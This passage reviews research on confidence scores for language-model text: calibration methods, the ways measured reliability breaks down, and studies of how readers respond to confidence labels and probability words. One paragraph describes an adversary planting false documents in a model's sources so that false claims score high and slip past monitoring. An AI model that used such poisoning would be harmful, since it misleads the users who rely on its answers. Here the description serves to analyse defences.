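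### Passages with confidence in the text

The methods so far attach scores to a passage after the model has written it. Band and colleagues instead trained Llama 2 7B to write phrases such as "I estimate with 75% confidence" into the passage itself. A long text has no single answer to compare with its confidence, so they define calibration through a reader. The reader sees the passage, then a related question, and assigns probabilities to possible answers. The text is calibrated for that reader if, when the reader gives the top answer 70%, that answer is right 70% of the time.

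The definition makes calibration depend on both the text and the reader, so the same passage could be calibrated for one person and not for another. In training, two language models stood in for the reader. One listed the possible answers, and the other gave each a probability. The reward was the logarithm of the right answer's probability. This reward heavily penalizes a passage for leaving out the answer, which scoring each claim separately can't do.

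The trained model led to much better-calibrated forecasts than a version trained only to be accurate, with similar or better accuracy. Tests with human readers gave the same result, though the researchers told the readers to ignore what they already knew. Calibration also improved on science questions and on biographies of 500 people, where the researchers checked each claim separately. Accuracy on the biographies rose too, partly because the model made vaguer claims.

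Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, have the model list its claims with a confidence for each, drop those below a threshold and print the confidence beside the rest. They train confidence and accuracy in separate stages because a model rewarded for both together tends to give every claim a high number. On one general set of questions, the AUROC of the claim scores rose from 0.54 to 0.67. On biographies, the share of true claims rose from 46% to 66%, but the AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.68 and the calibration error grew from 0.12 to 0.19. There the model made fewer errors but did not get better at marking them, so a printed "80%" would still need checking against known cases, like any other score.

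### When the measured reliability lapses

All of these figures depend on someone knowing which claims are true. Suppose checkers mislabel 5% of the claims at random. The high stage of the invented example would then appear 90.5% accurate instead of 95%, and the low stage 32% instead of 30%. An automatic checker that shares the model's misconceptions can instead make the high stage look more accurate than it is. Cherian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo both to write the medical answers and to judge whether reference answers supported them, and language models had written some of those references.

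Some claims can't be checked until much later. If it takes three months to learn whether a prediction was right, and the developer replaces the model every four months, users will have measured figures only during each model's last month of use. Ordinary alarms can also take time to check, and the operators of the system that predicts emergency hospitalizations within 14 days must wait up to two weeks to learn whether an alert was true. But people seldom dispute whether a patient went to the hospital, while generated text can include claims that experts may never settle, such as what caused a war.

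Claims also fail together. If a model confuses two people with the same name, most of a biography may be wrong. This makes the sampling errors in the table too small. If each passage contributes *m* claims to a stage, and *r* is the correlation between errors in the same passage, the standard error should be multiplied by

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)r}$$

With seven high-stage claims per passage and a correlation of 0.2, the high stage's standard error rises from 0.8 to 1.2 points. Correlation also affects the chance that a whole passage is correct. Ten high-stage claims have a 60% chance of all being true if errors are independent, but a 95% chance if the ten are always true or false together. Mohri and Hashimoto avoid this problem by counting whole passages. *GridAnchor* requires independent claims for its limit. It acknowledges that claims about the same physical system are not independent, so it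 also tests the error rate directly. Alarms have the same weakness when one storm or power fault sets off many sensors.

Updating the model can invalidate the measurements. Chen and colleagues set a conformal threshold using claims from GPT-4, then applied it to text from Qwen3-4B. The share of fully true answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and most of all on math problems. A new prompt, a new claim splitter or a different kind of user could have similar effects.

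The same thing happens to physical alarms, and Xu and Sankar measured which parts of theirs were affected. When they set the threshold and curve at four junctions and used them at a fifth, the alarm detected 86% of hidden vehicles, down from 88%, and gave slightly fewer false alarms. When they also retrained the sound classifier without recordings from the fifth junction, detection fell to 76% and false alarms rose from 107 to 282 per hour. On a moving car, the alarm detected only 29% of hidden vehicles. Switching to a new language model is probably more like retraining the classifier than moving to a new junction, because it changes how the scores relate to the truth.

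Regular rechecking can reveal such changes, but small ones take many checks to find. Among 100 new claims from the high stage, an engineer would expect about 5 false ones if nothing had changed and 17 after the shift to the harder subject, a difference that is easy to notice. The engineer would have to check about 1,000 claims for a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 95% to 93%. The number of claims in each stage also offers a clue, and counting them doesn't require checking whether they are true. In the example, the high stage's share of all claims fell from 70% to 56%.

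An adversary can defeat this clue by planting false documents where the model looks for sources. Suppose this adds 50 false claims to every 1,000, and all of them score high. The high stage's accuracy drops from 95% to 89%, but its share of all claims rises only from 70% to 71%. Comparing repeated answers won't expose the planted claims if the model reads the same documents each time.

Chen and colleagues simulated something similar by replacing true claims with plausible false ones, and the share of fully true answers dropped sharply below the target. Also adding enough false claims to the checked sample restored the share, but many more answers then came out empty. An airport scanner is open to the same kind of attack, since a smuggler can pack explosives to look harmless.

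Misleading questions can have much the same effect without an attacker. Abbasli and colleagues' claim-level method had a calibration error for GPT-4o of 0.006 on ordinary trivia but 0.412 on questions built around common misconceptions. Cross-examination, in which a model questions an answer to look for contradictions, reduced GPT-4o's error on those questions to 0.112. The same technique gave an error of 0.997 for Mistral 7B.

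Facts the text leaves out receive no score. A summary of a drug's benefits could consist entirely of true, high-stage claims and still omit a dangerous interaction. Conformal filters can make this worse because they remove some true claims and can't add missing ones.

Ordinary alarms miss events too, but the container alarm shows a green light for every container it passes, so an engineer can count the faulty ones among them. A text has no similar record of the facts it leaves out. Researchers can identify these omissions in a test by listing the facts that a good answer should contain. Liu and Wang use questions with such lists to check that their model does not become accurate by saying less.

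Xu and Sankar's alarm can treat something missing as evidence because it has an expectation to compare with. A vehicle loud enough to hear should normally be visible, so if the camera shows none, the vehicle is probably hidden. A hospital could similarly check discharge summaries against a list of required items, such as allergies and drug interactions. This would catch only the omissions that the people who wrote the list had anticipated.

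## How readers respond to confidence shown with generated text

A graded warning on a text is useful only if readers respond to it sensibly. At present, most readers see no score and judge an answer by how it is written. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well readers judge answers this way. They showed 122 people a model's answers with its usual explanations and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers also scored each answer using token probabilities but did not show participants these scores.

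| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's score | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers did only slightly better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they also tended to think the models more accurate than they were.

### What readers take from the wording

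In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write each explanation in three lengths and with three openings: "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure". Readers' confidence rose with each step up in stated confidence. It also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

Each answer appeared with every wording, so the wording carried no information about accuracy. To estimate the effect of informative wording, the researchers later analyzed only the ratings where the wording matched the model's score, such as "I am not sure" with a low score. This simulates a three-stage display with two thresholds. In these ratings, readers' confidence was better calibrated than with the usual explanations, and it distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately.

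Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however. Most participants knew little about the subjects and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. If one of four options has a 39% chance of being right, the other three average about 20% each, so a reader who can't check should keep the model's answer despite the warning.

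Small changes in the words that introduce an answer can greatly change how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The published shares are all multiples of 4%, so each phrase probably had about 25 judgments. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be due to chance, but the difference between 4% and 96% is not.

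*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. However, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a finding by Xu and colleagues that expressing medium uncertainty increased trust. It also describes earlier research in which models writing in English were less accurate when they used words of certainty, so readers would do better to ignore such a model's wording than to follow it.

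### Scores for words, steps and whole answers

Villavicencio and colleagues' own experiment compared ways of displaying scores. They gave 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding. They were divided equally among four displays:

- no scores
- one stated confidence for the whole answer, shown as a bar
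- a stated confidence for each step of the reasoning, shown on a map of arguments for and against the main claim
- red highlighting on words with low token probability

| Display | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Scores for reasoning steps | 82% | 52% | 65% |
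| Highlighted words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Highlighting words raised overall agreement from 67% to 73%, a statistically significant increase, but people agreed more often with both right and wrong answers. If we count agreement with a right answer as a hit and agreement with a wrong one as a false alarm, readers' *d'* was about 0.9 without scores and 1.0 with highlighting, so the highlighting mostly lowered their threshold for agreeing. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that highlighting some words reassured people about the rest of the text. That seems plausible, since most words in a fluent answer are easy to predict and so aren't highlighted, whether or not the answer is true.

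Scores for reasoning steps did not change how often people agreed, but they reduced outside checking. People searched the web for 25% of answers with scores, compared with 34% without, and clicked on links less often. Less checking isn't necessarily bad. In the container experiments, people with a graded alarm checked fewer red alarms, which were usually right. Here, too, searches fell from 27% to 15% for right answers but only from 33% to 32% for wrong ones. However, link clicks fell for both, and the paper's separate figures for clicks are inconsistent. The map also rearranged the answer into arguments, so the layout may have affected checking as much as the scores did.

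None of the displays significantly changed how often people's final answers were correct. People's average confidence in their own final answers fell from 4.25 on a five-point scale to 4.09 with a single score for the model's whole answer, and to 3.96 with scores for reasoning steps. Some participants complained that they couldn't tell where the scores came from, or that the scores didn't match the quality of the model's answers.

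### High and low confidence labels

In a much larger experiment, reported in *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American chatbot users one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and the wrong drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence: a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase accompanied by sources. Others saw only sources or no indicator.

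On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, participants gave answers marked as high confidence an average rating of 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62. They also rated right answers 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62 on average. The marked confidence level and the correctness of the answer therefore had about the same small effect on perceived accuracy.

The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust in the chatbot rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. The initial differences in trust between the kinds of indicator disappeared, which is unsurprising because an indicator adds no information about an answer once the reader knows whether it is right.

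Trust fell more, on average, among people who had seen a high-confidence sign (0.57 points) than among those who had seen a low-confidence one (0.41). Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge confident errors harshly, and that developers may do better to err toward low confidence. But people who saw a high-confidence sign also tended to rate the chatbot more favorably at first, so some of the difference may exist only because their trust started higher.

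Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed eight chatbot users. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Someone who thinks "85%" means the answer has already been checked has little reason to check it again, while someone who thinks 15% of the text is wrong might look for the errors.

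In a survey of 1,000 American users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice. Yet asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources.

### Probability words

Intelligence agencies have struggled for decades with how readers interpret words like "likely". Sherman Kent's 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* discusses an official US estimate that described an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 as "a serious possibility" but gave no probability.

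The agencies now have a standard scale. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive also known as ICD 203, comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees them. Analysts who express a likelihood in words must use one of two sets of terms:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
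| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

This scale defines only the labels, although it looks like a seven-stage warning display. Someone has to count outcomes to learn how often events that analysts call "likely" happen. The bands also may not fit the reader's decisions. The editor in the earlier example keeps claims with a probability above 90%, deletes those below 60% and checks the rest. For that editor, "very likely" includes claims to keep and claims to check, and "likely" includes claims to check and claims to delete.

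The scale leaves out "possible", a word people interpret in especially varied ways. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), studies have found meanings from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take probability words to mean a higher probability when the event is common or when its consequences are severe. A reader might therefore take a "possible" toxic leak to be more likely than a "possible" labeling error, even if the writer meant the same probability by both.

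ODNI also distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgment, and forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. In a paper written around 2019 and released later, the National Intelligence University (2024) reports that agencies still defined confidence levels differently and that their readers had trouble understanding them. Most reports also seemed to default to "moderate" confidence. Readers can't learn much about which reports to trust from a level that appears on most of them, and the same is true of the few numbers that language models give most often.

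Analysts may not use the scale much, though the evidence cited here is one person's recollection rather than a count. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who worked on thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage followed it. The article proposes four bands instead of seven.

Language models interpret probability words much as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5, to convert 11 words and phrases into numbers. On average, the models put the words in the same order as people but gave most of them higher values. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%. The models' values for "likely" and "unlikely" were also more consistent, adding up to about 96%, while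 people's added up to 85%.

An earlier study, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), found more disagreement. It compared GPT-4 with a survey of 123 people and found significant differences for 12 of 17 expressions. The medians for "likely" were 15 points apart, but those for "almost certain" and "about even" were the same.

These tests present the words with little or no context. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same word a higher number when it came with a statement the models treated as true. People did this too, but much less. A model that summarizes an intelligence report could therefore change the strength of the report's warnings.

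Neither test shows whether a model's own "likely" is accurate. A model could define "likely" as 70%, as its reader does, and still attach it to claims that are true only half the time.

### What separates these studies from the alarm experiments

The stages in the container experiments had very different positive predictive values (PPVs), but Warren and colleagues assigned confidence levels independently of correctness. A high-confidence answer was therefore no more likely to be right than a low-confidence one. In alarm terms, each level had a likelihood ratio of 1, and the best response was to ignore it. The small effect on readers shows how much they believe a label they know nothing about, not that they would ignore an informative one.

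Villavicencio and colleagues used GPT-4o mini's scores without selecting them for quality, because they wanted to reproduce what current systems might display. Their results are useful evidence about such displays, but not about displays of calibrated scores.

The researchers selected answers so that half were wrong, which would also have made a calibrated display inaccurate. A label's PPV depends on the share of answers that are right, so a "90%" that was accurate on questions the model mostly gets right would be too high for this selection. To test a calibrated display, researchers must keep the usual mix of right and wrong answers or recompute the labels.

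The other main difference is that the Berlin participants practiced with feedback before the main task. Warren's participants saw one answer each, and Villavicencio's saw eight without learning which were right.

People judge language models much better when they get feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot that did not display its confidence. Some chatbots had argued for the right answer in every earlier conversation and others for the wrong one. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, the reliable chatbots persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable ones 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned which chatbots to believe.

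Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, come closest to combining informative confidence with practice, although they did not use generated text. In each of 50 trials, their 200 participants watched a brief animation of colored dots, saw a simulated AI's verdict on which color had more dots, with a confidence rounded to the nearest 10%, and judged whether the verdict was right. They then immediately learned whether it was. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence could help participants judge the verdict.

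| Confidence scores | People's accuracy, first ten trials | People's accuracy, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Shifted upward (overconfident) | 55% | 87% |
| Shifted downward (underconfident) | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for scores that were too high or too low, but had much more trouble when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. Of the people shown these reversed scores, 44% were still right no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 trials. With enough feedback, readers may be able to partly recalibrate scores themselves, provided that higher scores go with better answers.

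The "standard" scores were not calibrated either. The settings that Li and Steyvers used to generate them imply that verdicts shown with 60% confidence were right about 96% of the time, and those shown with 40% only about 4%. Participants had to learn what the numbers meant instead of reading them as the chance that a verdict was right.

These scores were also far more informative than a language model's usually are. An ideal reader would have judged 97% of the verdicts correctly, which corresponds to a *d'* of about 3.8. In the last ten trials, people with standard scores accepted 90% of right verdicts and 18% of wrong ones, a *d'* of 2.2. If the scores for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, AUROC and *d'* are related by

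$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The AUROC of 0.75 for GPT-3.5's scores then corresponds to a *d'* of only about 1.

Learning from such scores would take much longer. Suppose a model's "95%" answers are right 85% of the time and its "80%" answers 70% of the time. Someone keeping careful records would need to check about 120 answers at each level to have a four-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A reader relying on memory would probably need more. A display could instead state the measured reliability, as the Berlin researchers did when they told participants how often their alarm was right. None of these studies tested that with generated text.

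Even with calibrated scores and practice, readers of generated text would differ from people who have only an alarm light, because readers can judge whether an answer sounds plausible and sometimes know the subject. They are more like the pilots who could see the traffic for themselves, or the people who judged colored dots with an aid. Graded advice brought little or no benefit in those experiments.

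None of these studies of generated text combined calibrated confidence with practice and feedback, and public studies that did are hard to find. Public experiments in which military or intelligence staff used a language model's confidence scores are also hard to find. Such staff could respond differently from online volunteers, since ICD 203 requires analysts to receive yearly training on its standards. The former analyst who wrote in The Cipher Brief asked ChatGPT how likely a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine was, using the article's proposed scale, and it replied "Possible (30–50%)". The article recommends this reply as material for debate among analysts but gives no measure of how often such replies turn out to be right.
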